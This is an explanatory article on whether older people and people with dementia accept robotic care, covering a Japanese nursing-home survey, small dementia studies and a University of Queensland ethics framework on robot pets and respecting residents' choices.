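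Many people in Japan aged 55 to 75 would choose robotic help for themselves. Cowen (2026), in *Do the elderly prefer robotic care?*, quotes a survey by Bertrand Achou and colleagues of 4,314 people in this age group. Each respondent chose between two nursing homes that differed only in who or what provided the care. In one, humans provided all of it. In the other, robots and other technology provided a substantial share of either communication, monitoring or help with moving around. Sixty-five percent preferred the home with robots, and on average respondents would pay 8% above the typical fee for it. Acceptance was highest for help with moving around and lowest for communication, which is what companion robots mostly offer. Since respondents knew what they were choosing, the result counts against the idea that robot care is always imposed on older people. But the survey did not test whether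 they would accept being mistaken about a robot.

People with dementia have seldom answered such questions themselves. *Independent Living for Older Adults with Cognitive Impairment* reports a study in which half of the participants with dementia thought a robot could make life more interesting. In the study, 73% of caregivers enjoyed interacting with the robot, compared with 43% of the people with dementia. Only 20% of the people with dementia valued their caregiver's opinion about it. The group may have been tiny, since 43% would fit three people out of seven. If the pattern holds in larger studies, a carer's enthusiasm would be a poor guide to what the user wants. *A scoping review of generative AI and digital twins in tackling loneliness* summarises focus groups with eight outpatients in Osaka with mild cognitive impairment and 17 other people in London. They saw the appeal of a companion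 robot with a language model, but worried about privacy and losing human contact.

### An ethics framework in development

A team at the University of Queensland is trying to turn such views into guidance on robot pets, lifelike dolls and virtual reality in dementia care. Inside Ageing's *Robotic pets spark debate in dementia care* reports that Wei Qi Koh, Divya Anantharaman and Jacki Liddle have spoken to people with dementia, families and aged-care workers, and that their team includes dementia advocates. The principles so far include putting residents' happiness first, keeping choice and control with them, and using technology to add to human care rather than replace it. Koh also wants homes to obtain the right consents and plan how they would phase out a device. The team next plans to seek agreement among the groups on how to apply the principles.

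That may be difficult, because one principle is to support "alternative realities" without deception, and going along with a resident's belief easily turns into reinforcing it. Putting happiness first can also conflict with choice and control, for instance when a resident refuses a robot that staff are confident would cheer her up. The team will need to say which principle takes priority. Sorell and Draper are clear that a refusal by someone with capacity should be accepted, and Nordgren's default is to accept a refusal from most people without capacity too.

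Families may disagree with residents too. Anantharaman says that some relatives feel uncomfortable seeing a loved one with a robot, even when it seems to do them good, and that staff must handle the conflict. Suppose a daughter asks a home to take away her mother's robot cat. If she says her mother would have been mortified, she is giving evidence of her mother's past wishes, and staff should ask what her mother used to say and how strongly she felt. If the daughter finds it painful to watch, staff could put the cat away during her visits, if her mother doesn't mind.
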